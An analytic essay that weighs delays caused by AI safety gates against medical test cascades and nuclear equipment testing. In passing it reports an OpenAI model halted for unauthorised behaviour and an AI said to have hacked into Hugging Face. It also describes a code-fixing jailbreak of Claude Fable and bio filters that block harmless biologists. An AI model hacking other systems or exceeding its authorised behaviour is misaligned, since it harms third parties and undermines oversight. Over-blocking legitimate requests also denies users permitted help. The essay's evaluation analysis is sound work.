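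DOT&E reports that operational tests, which come late in a weapon's development, keep finding problems that earlier tests had found and nobody had fixed. It also observes that problems are easier to fix the earlier they are found. A manager who leaves a known fault unfixed to save time will later see the weapon held up at the final gate, and may blame the gate for a delay that the fault caused.

### What held up AI models in 2026?

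Nobody has done a study like DOT&E's for AI, but enough is known about six delays from 2026 to sort them by cause. All six involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and the stated reason was never that a test needed more time.

The most common reason for delay was that a safeguard wasn't ready. Amodei described one such delay in an October reply to a critic of Anthropic's safety record (reprinted by thezvi). He wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, which are strong at hacking, in February, but didn't release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, puts the hold at four months. During that time a limited set of partners used the models for defence, so part of the delay gave defenders a head start, which would have been useful even if the safeguards had been ready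 sooner.

Anthropic's hold on general releases in November has a similar cause. Scripps News reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The blog Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that pick out dangerous requests.

The company's postponement of pretraining is an odder case, because there was no model to test. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved the start back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if safety progress was not good enough by January.

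Anthropic had already mentioned this delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. As Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus, the company had "recently" decided to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to make the weights harder to steal. On this account, the delay was for fixing a weakness in the company's own defences, which no test of the new model could have revealed because the model didn't exist yet.

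OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the AI case most like the 87 weapons programmes in which a test exposed a fault. OpenAI's training pause in August followed an accident. The company had announced in July that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

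The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the hardest case to classify, because the people involved disagreed about whether there was a fault. In June the White House used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already in use. Its stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #173*, written a week into the suspension, the jailbreak was to ask Fable to fix some code. Fable would find the weaknesses to repair them, and a hacker could then work out how to exploit the original version. Amazon had reported this to the government, and officials complained that Amodei did not take it seriously enough.

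The newsletter argues that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the same weaknesses, so shutting down Fable did little to hinder attackers. It also argues that Anthropic could not make the repair the government demanded, because a model that can write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. If both points are right, the suspension was a false alarm, its standard was impossible to meet, and the whole delay was wasted. The newsletter is a biased source, though, and officials may have had reasons they didn't publish. Either way, the delay came from a dispute over what a result meant, so a faster test would not have shortened it.

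Testing time has been a stated reason for delay in earlier years, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first Claude, partly to continue internal safety testing and partly to avoid setting off a race between companies.

Six cases from two companies can't show how often testing delays a release. A three-day delay probably never reaches the newspapers, and a developer that shortens its tests to keep a launch date has no delay to report. The cases also don't rule out delay from the gates themselves. A company with no standard to meet would presumably have released Mythos months earlier, so Anthropic's standard caused most of that delay even if the tests caused none. People who object to gates often mean this kind of delay, and faster testing would do little to reduce it. Their objection has to be that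 the standard is too strict or that the safeguard isn't worth the wait.

### What did the delays cost?

Amodei wrote in his October reply that releasing Mythos to everyone would have been much more rational economically, and that by holding it back Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he claims more broadly that the company has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points".

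He has also explained why six weeks is a long time. He said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese developer.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. If that is literally true, a model that sits unreleased for four months loses roughly 21 to 37 per cent of its lead, which fits Amodei's "significant chunk" quite well. After six weeks it would lose 8 to 15 per cent. PitchBook probably didn't intend the half-life as a precise measurement, and it adds that the cost of switching to another supplier doesn't fade in the same way. A customer that has built Claude into its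 software is unlikely to leave over a six-week delay.

According to Tech Trenches, which quotes the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could reduce its revenue. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic considered these effects possible, but not that they were large.

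A safeguard can cause problems after release that a count of the weeks lost beforehand would not include. Amodei describes Anthropic's filters against biological weapons as painful for the company, because they block many harmless requests from biologists in order to miss almost no dangerous ones. He says competitors sometimes use this as a selling point for their own models.

Several signs suggest that the company could withstand the delays. On 2 June, after most of the Mythos hold had passed, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still put Anthropic in "pole position" ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, although it warned that the lead could be fleeting. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. While calling for a slower pace, it also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The pretraining delay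 does not affect models that customers can already use.

Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay. This is weak evidence of how investors judged the essay. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy it whatever they thought of the essay. At most, the rise shows that investors didn't treat six weeks as a disaster.

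A delay that a leader with $81 billion can absorb might ruin a smaller company. Tech Trenches makes this argument about Amodei's proposals for legislation, under which a developer still trying to reach the frontier would pay for the same tests and waits with a fraction of the money. Anthropic's history suggests that the timing of a delay matters too. In 2022 it decided to hold back the first Claude, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and captured the public's attention. TIME judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Holding Claude back did not prevent the race he had hoped to avoid.

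### Can outsiders check the original schedule?

All these estimates depend on knowing when the model would otherwise have come out, and the critics have a strong point here. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it begins. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead.

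The published dates are also vague. A move from November to January could be a delay of about five to thirteen weeks, and "at least six weeks" rules out only the bottom of that range. Even with an exact figure, we would not know how late the finished model will be, because that depends on whether pretraining was on the critical path.

The prospectus is some evidence that Anthropic did postpone something. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes, and Anthropic made its statement about the delay a month before Amodei publicly presented the delay as a safety measure. But the prospectus confirms only that the company made a choice, for a stated reason. It does not rule out that the run would have started late anyway.

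thezvi's criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is milder. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give up something real, but he thinks that at other times circumstances the public can't see have left it no choice. If that happened with any of the delays in 2026, Anthropic gave up less for safety in that case than it claims. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession in September that Anthropic's staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from its safety reports.

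Someone with access could check this without much difficulty. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company disclosed the pretraining delay three days before they finished. A developer could give such an evaluator its planned dates before any gate applies, and let the evaluator publish how far the actual dates moved and why.

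## When does one test set off a chain of others?

Most of the delays above began when a test found a real fault. A test can also delay a project that has no fault, because people who see a worrying result usually order more tests. Medical researchers call the further tests, visits and treatments a cascade.

### How often is an alarm false?

Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a harmless model, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent (a false alarm on one does not change the chance of a false alarm on another), the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. With 20 tests, it rises to about 64 per cent.

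To bring the overall chance down to 5 per cent with ten tests, the developer would have to cut each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.5 per cent. It could do this by raising the score that counts as an alarm, but each test would then miss more real dangers.

In practice, tests overlap. Two quizzes about viruses, for example, will tend to flag the same models. Ten copies of one test would all go wrong together, but only 5 per cent of the time. For ten real tests, the chance that at least one goes wrong is probably between 5 and 40 per cent.

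The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose 1 per cent of systems are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless systems. Out of 10,000 systems, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, would be right.

In general, if *p* is the share of systems that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

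*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The obvious response to an alarm is to run a second test. If it is independent of the first and equally good, it will also flag 81 of the 90 dangerous systems and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones that the first test flagged. About 77 per cent of the systems flagged by both tests are dangerous, but requiring both alarms lets 19 dangerous systems through instead of 10. The table compares this with acting on an alarm from either test.

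| Rule | Dangerous systems caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two tests, act if both raise an alarm | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two tests, act if either raises an alarm | 99 | 965 | 9% |

The 77 per cent figure holds only if the second test is independent of the first. If both tests use questions that the model saw during training, they may overstate its skill in the same way, and a second alarm will add little evidence.

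Repeat tests are also open to abuse, because a developer that keeps testing until a model passes will eventually release almost anything. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of flagging a dangerous model, and the developer can run up to five independent tests, the model would fail all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The developer would therefore release 41 per cent of dangerous models. Developers can prevent this by deciding how many repeats to run, and how to combine the results, before seeing the first one.

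In this example, 585 of the 10,000 systems need a second test. The second tests cost more in total than the original tests only if each one costs more than about 17 times as much as an original test. In medicine, the next step after a cheap test can easily cost that much.

### Do routine tests make cataract surgery safer?

In a cataract operation, a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens, usually while the patient is awake. The operation is very safe, but most patients are old and many have other illnesses, so doctors often first order blood tests and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, published in 2000 by the American government health agency AHRQ, reports that these tests cost Medicare, the federal insurance programme for most older Americans, about $150 million a year. Medicare paid for about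 1.5 million cataract operations in 1996, so the tests cost roughly $100 per operation.

Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000), in *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, randomly assigned 19,557 operations at nine centres to go ahead with or without a standard set of tests. Doctors took a medical history and examined the patient in both groups. According to *Routine testing before cataract surgery did not reduce medical adverse events*, the people who judged the outcomes did not know which patients had had the tests.

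The complication rate was 31.3 per 1,000 operations both with and without testing. During surgery it was 19.7 with testing and 19.2 without, and in the following week it was 12.1 with and 12.6 without. Schein and colleagues also split the patients by age, sex, race, general health and medical history, and found no group that benefited from testing.

The trial could have missed a small benefit from testing. With about 9,600 operations in each group, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 5 complications per 1,000. *Is Preoperative Medical Testing Needed for Cataract Surgery?* (Kirchner, 2000) reports that doctors who reviewed the cases thought testing might have prevented or lessened 5.9 per cent of the complications during surgery and 16.4 per cent of those afterwards among untested patients. That is about 3 per 1,000 operations, which is within the margin of error. Most complications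 in both groups were high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

The trial also excluded patients who were under 50, needed general anaesthesia, or had had a heart attack in the previous three months, so its results don't justify dropping tests for these groups.

Kirchner cites a national survey in which most eye surgeons, anaesthetists and internists thought routine testing unnecessary. They said they ordered the tests anyway because their institution required them, they worried about lawsuits, or they assumed another doctor wanted the results.

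Later evidence was consistent with the trial. *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a review of three trials with a total of 21,531 patients, in which testing raised costs 2.5-fold without reducing complications. It also cites a study of 440,857 cataract patients, more than half of whom still had a preoperative test.

### What followed the electrocardiograms?

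Schein and colleagues counted complications but not the further care that the tests led to. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) used Medicare bills to count that care in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*. They followed 110,183 people without known heart disease who had cataract surgery in 2014 or 2015. Of these, 12,408 (11.3 per cent) had an ECG that their doctor had billed as preparation for the operation.

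Within 90 days, 1,978 of those 12,408 people (15.9 per cent) had at least one event that might have been part of a cascade. A quarter of the 1,978 had four or more. Most had another heart test and about half saw a heart specialist, but only 40 had a treatment.

Old people often see heart specialists anyway, so the 16 per cent includes care that had nothing to do with the ECG. Bills don't record why a doctor ordered something, so the researchers had to estimate the ECG's effect indirectly.

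Three doctors on the research team and two consulting cardiologists listed events that could plausibly follow from an abnormal ECG, such as an ultrasound of the heart. The researchers then counted these events in the ECG group and among 97,775 patients who had had no heart test before surgery. For the patients without a test, the 90 days began 13 days before the operation, because the other group had their ECGs an average of 13 days before surgery.

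The ECG group had 50.4 events per 100 people and the comparison group had 37.0, a difference of 13.4. Adjusting for age, other illnesses, place of residence and a few other characteristics reduced the difference to 10.9. Some of the extra heart tests could have been further routine preparation for surgery, so the researchers also left out every ECG, stress test and heart ultrasound done before the operation. This reduced the difference to 5.1. They therefore estimate that 100 ECGs lead to between 5 and 11 extra events.

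Medicare also spent $565 more per person on the listed kinds of care in the ECG group, about ten times the price of an ECG (just over $50). Nationally, this additional care cost about $35 million a year, on top of $3.3 million for the ECGs.

The $565 is an average over everyone who had an ECG, including the 84 per cent with no follow-up. If it all came from the other 16 per cent, they would average about $3,500 each, nearly 70 times the price of an ECG. That is far above the 17 times in the earlier example, so the follow-up could cost much more than the tests even though most patients had none.

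Whether an ECG led to follow-up seems to depend partly on the doctor. The odds of a possible cascade were 26 per cent higher when a heart specialist performed the ECG than when a primary care doctor did. They were also higher for older and sicker patients, and slightly higher in areas with more cardiologists. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that doctors order follow-up because they want more information, worry about lawsuits, or think the patient expects it. These patients were in the part of Medicare that pays for each service separately, so a doctor who ordered less would often earn less.

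Doctors don't follow up every abnormal result, though. In older studies of healthy surgical patients, as many as 43 per cent of preoperative ECGs looked abnormal. If the rate was similar here, doctors didn't follow up most of the abnormal results.

### Do cascades find real disease?

The cardiologist Koka, in *Low Value Testing and Unmet Cascades*, argues that the study relies too much on bills. A patient may mention chest pain at the visit before surgery, and a busy office may bill the ECG as preparation for the operation. The study would then count the proper investigation of that chest pain as a wasteful cascade. Koka adds that only 11 per cent of patients had an ECG, which makes it more likely that doctors chose patients they were worried about than if 80 per cent had had one.

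Another result in the study supports his point. The ECG group cost Medicare $1,707 more per person, and about $1,100 of that was for care outside the researchers' list. An ECG is unlikely to cause so much unrelated care in 90 days. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the patients who had ECGs may have been sicker in ways that the bills didn't show. If so, some of the $565 would have been spent anyway, and the estimate of ten times the cost of the ECGs is probably too high.

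Of the 12,408 people who had an ECG, 1,717 had further tests or treatment for a possible heart problem. Koka also argues that this follow-up found a lot of real heart disease, but he counts all 1,717 people (13 per cent, by his calculation) as having an important heart condition, and many of them may have been healthy. New heart diagnoses were only slightly more common in the ECG group, at 10.4 per 100 people compared with 9.2 in the other group. After adjustment, every 1,000 ECGs were associated with about 12 extra diagnoses and 3 extra treatments. The billing records don't record whether those patients were better off.

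Koka makes a stronger point when he questions the purpose of the tests. Schein and colleagues followed patients for only a week after surgery. An ECG that makes no difference to an eye operation might still reveal heart disease that would have killed the patient five years later, and the trial would not have recorded this benefit.

But that is an argument for screening all old people's hearts, whether or not they have cataracts. An American expert panel that Ganguli and colleagues cite has warned that screening low-risk people without symptoms can lead to unnecessary invasive procedures and treatment. According to AHRQ, Schein and colleagues concluded that doctors should order the tests only for patients who would need them even without surgery.

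A survey that Koka mentions helps explain why doctors disagree about cascades. More than 70 per cent said that cascades turned up something important and treatable several times a year, while about 60 per cent said that cascades often found nothing. Both can be true of the same doctor. At the 15 per cent accuracy in the earlier example, a doctor who followed up 20 alarms a year would find three real cases and 17 false ones, and would remember the three real cases much more easily.

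### Did the wait for tests cause falls?

People with cataracts see poorly and are more likely to fall, so a test that postpones their operation could lead to injury. *Preoperative Medical Testing and Falls in Medicare Beneficiaries Awaiting Cataract Surgery* (Chen, McLeod and colleagues, 2021) studied 248,345 Medicare patients from the time a clinic measured their eye for the new lens. It compared the patients of "high-testing" doctors, who tested at least 75 per cent of their patients, with those of doctors who tested few.

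If sicker patients got more tests in the ECG study, tested patients would do worse even if the tests were harmless. Comparing doctors avoids some of this problem, because a doctor who tests nearly everyone is not picking out the sicker patients.

Having a high-testing doctor was associated with a delay of about 8 days. Among these doctors' patients, 8.2 per cent waited at least 90 days, compared with 5.5 per cent of other patients. Before surgery, 1.0 per cent of them fell within 90 days of the eye measurement, compared with 0.7 per cent of the others, a reported increase of 43 per cent.

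The 43 per cent is a raw comparison, and the two groups may have differed in ways that affect falls, such as age or health. After the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, the odds of a fall were only 10 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 19 per cent. With a base rate of 0.7 per cent, that would be about one extra fall for every 1,400 patients.

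The researchers then also adjusted for waiting time, which amounts to comparing patients who waited equally long. If tests cause falls by making people wait, this should remove most of the effect, but the adjustment only reduced it from 10 per cent to 7 per cent (with an interval from 0 to 15). A blood test is unlikely to cause a fall weeks later, so much of the remaining 7 per cent may reflect unmeasured differences between patients. On that reading, the delay accounts for less than a third of an already small effect.

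An observational study like this can't show that testing caused the delay or the falls, because nobody assigned the doctors at random. A practice that tests everyone may also be slow to book operations, or may serve frailer patients. Schein and colleagues did assign testing at random, but they recorded complications only from the day of surgery onwards, so their trial can't show whether testing leads to falls before surgery.

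According to AHRQ, the trial's researchers checked whether doctors had cancelled or postponed operations because of test results, and found no sign of it. If testing did cause the 8-day delay, most of it probably came from arranging the tests, which would hold up even a patient whose results were all normal.

### What happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet?

Anthropic ran a short chain of extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lasting a week, after staff warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), the warning reached Amodei on Slack in mid-February 2025, when the model was days from release.

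Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz at the time. The team shut itself in a hotel room with outside biosecurity consultants and ran a series of tests on the model, with Amodei joining by video. The staff offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours, which would have saved the release date. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way. He later called the brief delay "painful". At the time, the company was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

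More than a week's delay was at stake. Anthropic's policy at the time sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and all its released models were at level 2 or below. Level 3 was for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or use such a weapon. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached level 3, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards and, until they were ready, weaken the model, block some of its answers, or hold it back.

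The evidence in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* includes an experiment in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Claude roughly doubled the average scores, from 24 to 50 per cent among outside participants and from 27 to 57 per cent among Anthropic's employees. One employee scored 91 per cent, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

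For several tests, Anthropic had set both a reassuring level and an alarming one.

| Test | Result | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plan, average score with Claude | 50% and 57% | below 50% | 80% |
| Weapon plan, score with Claude divided by score without | about 2.1 | 2.8 or less | 5 or more |
| Long virology task | 69.7% | below 50% | above 80% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | none given | 27 of 33 |

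The virology result fell between the two levels, where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. So Anthropic had planned for some results to lead to further tests. With a single pass mark, it would have had to clear or fail the model on an ambiguous score. A wider gap between the levels leads to fewer wrong decisions but makes chains of tests more common.

Anthropic also made false alarms more likely by testing six versions of the model, from an early one to the final release, and using the highest score in its internal report. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 26 per cent. Versions of one model have a lot in common, so the real increase was probably smaller. Using the highest score makes sense if missing a real danger is much worse than a week of extra work.

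The review also expanded. Normally the red team writes a report and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises it. This time the two teams went through several rounds of this because Anthropic found the early results complicated, and it consulted outside experts at the end. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far enough from level 3 not to need level 3 safeguards. Even so, it sped up work on filters for dangerous requests and said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need those safeguards.

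### Why is a false alarm harder to recognise in AI?

When an ECG suggests heart disease, a doctor can examine the heart directly with an ultrasound or a catheter. Anthropic had no equivalent, because no one would have a novice build a real biological weapon as a test, so it followed up with further indirect tests. Anthropic said it was not sure to what extent higher scores on such tests translate into real ability, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge.

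Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, raised the same question about the whole industry that June. If all the tests leave out the same important step, such as growing the pathogen in a laboratory, they will tend to be wrong together. Adding more tests would then make the developer more confident but not more accurate. So the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less capable than feared is a careful judgement, and calling the warning a false alarm assumes that judgement was right.

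The share of dangerous systems is also harder to know. Doctors can estimate how common a heart condition is from thousands of similar patients, and it changes slowly. Each new AI model is likely to be more capable than the last, so the share that are dangerous may rise. In the earlier example, an alarm is right 15 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of systems are dangerous. If 30 per cent are dangerous, an alarm from the same test is right 89 per cent of the time. A developer that has just investigated a false alarm may be tempted to discount the next one, even though a more capable model is a reason to take it more seriously.

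The next alarm at Anthropic came within months. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, which it called "precautionary and provisional". TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company could return the model to level 2 if further testing showed that it didn't need the stricter standard. This approach allows a model to be released before the chain of tests is finished, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary safeguard instead of a late release.

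In September 2026, according to WDBO, Anthropic said that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer say this with certainty about its current models. This doesn't show whether the February 2025 warning was false, because that warning was about people with basic training, who need help with different things.

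Some of the work that follows a false alarm in AI is also useful for later models, whereas a heart scan that finds nothing is useful only to the patient who had it. The filters that Anthropic hurried to build after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet could protect its successors too, and the staff had learned how to run the tests. If the next model was going to need this work anyway, Anthropic had mostly just done it early.

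Doctors and AI developers also have different incentives when deciding when to stop testing. Many American doctors get paid for further tests and worry about being sued if they skip one, so medical cascades probably run too long. An AI developer loses money while it delays a model's release, and its own executives decide whether an alarm was false, so its cascades are more likely to stop too soon. Amodei's refusal of the 72-hour schedule is evidence that testing didn't stop too soon in February 2025, though the account comes from Amodei himself.

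The 5 per cent error rate in the examples above is invented, and knowing the real rate would help. To measure it, a developer would have to run its tests on many models that it knew to be harmless. It could get a rough estimate from old models that the public has used for years, although the lack of an attack wouldn't prove them safe. It could also publish how many alarms its tests had raised and how many it had later dismissed. That would be harder for biological weapons, where Anthropic considers some thresholds and results too sensitive to publish and shares the full assessment only with its outside testers.

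## Can a safety test itself do damage?

Some safety tests directly damage the system or harm people who aren't involved in the test. A test that raises a false alarm wastes time but usually leaves the system unchanged.

Engineers know this problem best from standby equipment, such as a hospital's emergency generator or the backup pumps at a nuclear plant. It sits idle most of the time, so the surest way to find out whether it will start is to start it. In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues describe four ways this can make a nuclear plant less safe. The test can upset the running plant and force the reactor to shut down. It can wear out the equipment. Staff can make a mistake when they put everything back, for example by leaving a valve closed. And the equipment may be out of service during the test, so it can't help in a real emergency.

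Some tests also expose people to the danger that the plant is trying to control. *Staff Actions to Reduce Testing at Power* (Stello, 1988) reported that testing accounted for about 20 per cent of the yearly radiation dose at a reactor. AI testing has a similar problem, because testers have to let a model attack a computer network to learn whether it can break in.

### How often should someone test a standby pump?

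Suppose a backup pump fails at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and nobody notices until the next test. Staff test it every *T* hours, and each test puts it out of service for *τ* hours.

The chance that the pump fails between two tests is about *λT*. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so a failed pump sits broken for *T*/2 hours on average before a test reveals it. That makes *λT* × *T*/2 broken hours per interval, or a share *λT*/2 of the time. The tests take up a further share *τ*/*T*. The average unavailability, meaning the share of time when the pump could not help in an emergency, is therefore:

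*λT*/2 + *τ*/*T*

Longer intervals increase the first term and reduce the second. To find the lowest total, set the derivative with respect to *T* to zero. This gives *λ*/2 − *τ*/*T*² = 0, so the best interval is:

*T* = √(2*τ*/*λ*)

For example, take a pump that fails on average once in 10,000 hours (*λ* = 0.0001) and a test that lasts two hours.

| Time between tests | Broken, and nobody knows | Out of service for a test | Total |
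|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.12% | 8.33% | 8.45% |
| 100 hours | 0.50% | 2.00% | 2.50% |
| 200 hours | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 400 hours | 2.00% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 730 hours (a month) | 3.65% | 0.27% | 3.92% |

The best test interval is 200 hours, which leaves the pump unavailable 2 per cent of the time. Daily testing raises this to about 8.5 per cent, twice as much as monthly testing, even if every test works perfectly. The interval doesn't have to be exact, because halving or doubling it adds only half a percentage point.

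The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, *λT* is small, and repairs take no time. It also assumes that a test never misses a failure or causes one. *On the optimal scheduling of periodic tests and maintenance* makes these last two assumptions for a more general version of the problem, so it treats its answer as the best anyone could achieve.

The calculation can easily include harm caused by the tests themselves. If one test in 100 leaves the pump broken until the next test, unavailability rises by about one percentage point whatever the interval, so the lowest possible unavailability is 3 per cent instead of 2. If each test also carries a small risk of an accident that the plant's managers consider as bad as six more hours out of service, *τ* is effectively 8 hours and the best interval doubles to 400 hours.

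The formula doesn't apply to AI models. A model's weights don't decay over time, so it has no constant failure rate. It becomes more dangerous when the developer changes it or connects it to new tools, or when users discover something new it can do. Testing doesn't wear a model out, and a developer can test one copy while other copies keep working, which makes *τ* almost zero. The formula would then give continuous testing as the best schedule, because it leaves out financial costs and any harm to outsiders.

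It fits some safeguards better. A filter, or the barrier meant to keep a test computer off the internet, can fail without anyone noticing until somebody checks.

### Did inspections break wartime aircraft?

The best-known example of harmful inspection comes from the Second World War. The biologist C. H. Waddington and his team studied repairs to the bombers of Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that hunted submarines. According to the pilots' association AOPA, they plotted unscheduled repairs against flying hours and found that repairs jumped after each routine 50-hour maintenance, then fell steadily until the next one.

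Ignizio's *The Waddington Effect, C4U Compliance and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* uses Waddington's data to show that repairs settled at roughly six per ten hours at about the time the next maintenance was due. If parts had been wearing out, repairs should have increased as maintenance approached. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

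The graph has other possible explanations. Crews might have looked harder for faults in an aircraft just back from the workshop, or mechanics might have returned aircraft with small jobs unfinished. The later results are better evidence that there was too much maintenance. STLE's *Sometimes less is better* reports that the effective size of the fleets grew by more than 60 per cent after the RAF acted on the team's advice.

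This 60 per cent doesn't measure the damage that inspections did, because Waddington's team recommended not only longer intervals but also better scheduling of mechanics, better written guidance, and an end to tasks that nobody had shown to be useful. Less maintenance would also have made more aircraft available even if it had no effect on breakdowns, because an aircraft can't fly while it is in the workshop. The pump in the table gains from fewer hours of testing in the same way.

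Waddington's result is about work in which mechanics take things apart and put them back together. Asking an AI model questions doesn't change its weights, so this kind of damage has no close equivalent in AI.

### Which tests did a nuclear regulator cut?

In 1986 the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania carried out 14,888 checks on its equipment, or over 40 a day. Its licence conditions required about 98 per cent of them. In February 1988 the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, asked their staff whether plants should keep doing so much testing while their reactors were running.

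Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the testing requirements line by line and visited five plants, looking for tests that might upset the plant, wear out equipment, expose workers to radiation without a good enough safety reason, or take more time than they were worth. Stello, who ran the agency's operations, reported that tests of the instruments that trigger safety systems caused most of the trouble. Some tests had forced reactors to shut down, but less than once per plant per year. Tests of emergency diesel generators and some backup pumps caused the most wear.

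Stello also reported that many of the failures that tests found came from dirt or from loose, bent or broken parts. Ordinary preventive maintenance should have dealt with these before they caused a failure. A test can only reveal that a pump is broken, whereas good maintenance can stop it from breaking, so technicians who spend all day testing may be neglecting more useful work. (Waddington's bombers are a reminder that maintenance can do harm as well.)

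The final review, NUREG-1366, came out in December 1992. *Associated Documents for Proposed Generic Letter on Reduced Testing Requirements* (Marcus, 1993) sets out its recommendations to relax testing in 27 areas for pressurized-water reactors and 15 for boiling-water reactors, the two types used in the United States. The table below gives some examples.

| Test | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
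| Moving the control rods (pressurized-water reactors) | monthly | quarterly |
| Turbine valves | weekly | quarterly, if the manufacturer agrees |
| Spray nozzles in the containment building | every 5 years | every 10 years |
| Remaining diesel generators, after one breaks down | every 8 hours at some plants | once, unless staff can rule out a shared fault |

The NRC also stopped requiring plants to bring diesel generators up to full load within about a minute in routine tests. Plants could follow the manufacturer's recommendations instead.

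The review did not find that testing was harmful in general. The NRC wrote in its letter to plant operators, *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993), that most testing of running reactors was important and that "only a small fraction" of the test intervals needed relaxing. The changes were voluntary, and the NRC told operators not to propose any that conflicted with their own experience.

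Spray nozzles cool the containment building in an emergency. In 1991 an air test at the San Onofre plant in California found seven of them clogged with a coating that had been in the pipes since 1977, although tests in 1980, 1983 and 1988 had produced acceptable results. The NRC kept its ten-year test interval for plants with stainless steel pipes, but required plants with carbon steel pipes, like San Onofre's, to justify any change.

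### When does a test do more harm than good?

The NRC's review relied mainly on engineers' judgement. Kim and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the same regulator, tried to calculate the risks instead. They considered a test worthwhile if the risk from the faults it detects was larger than the risk the test creates.

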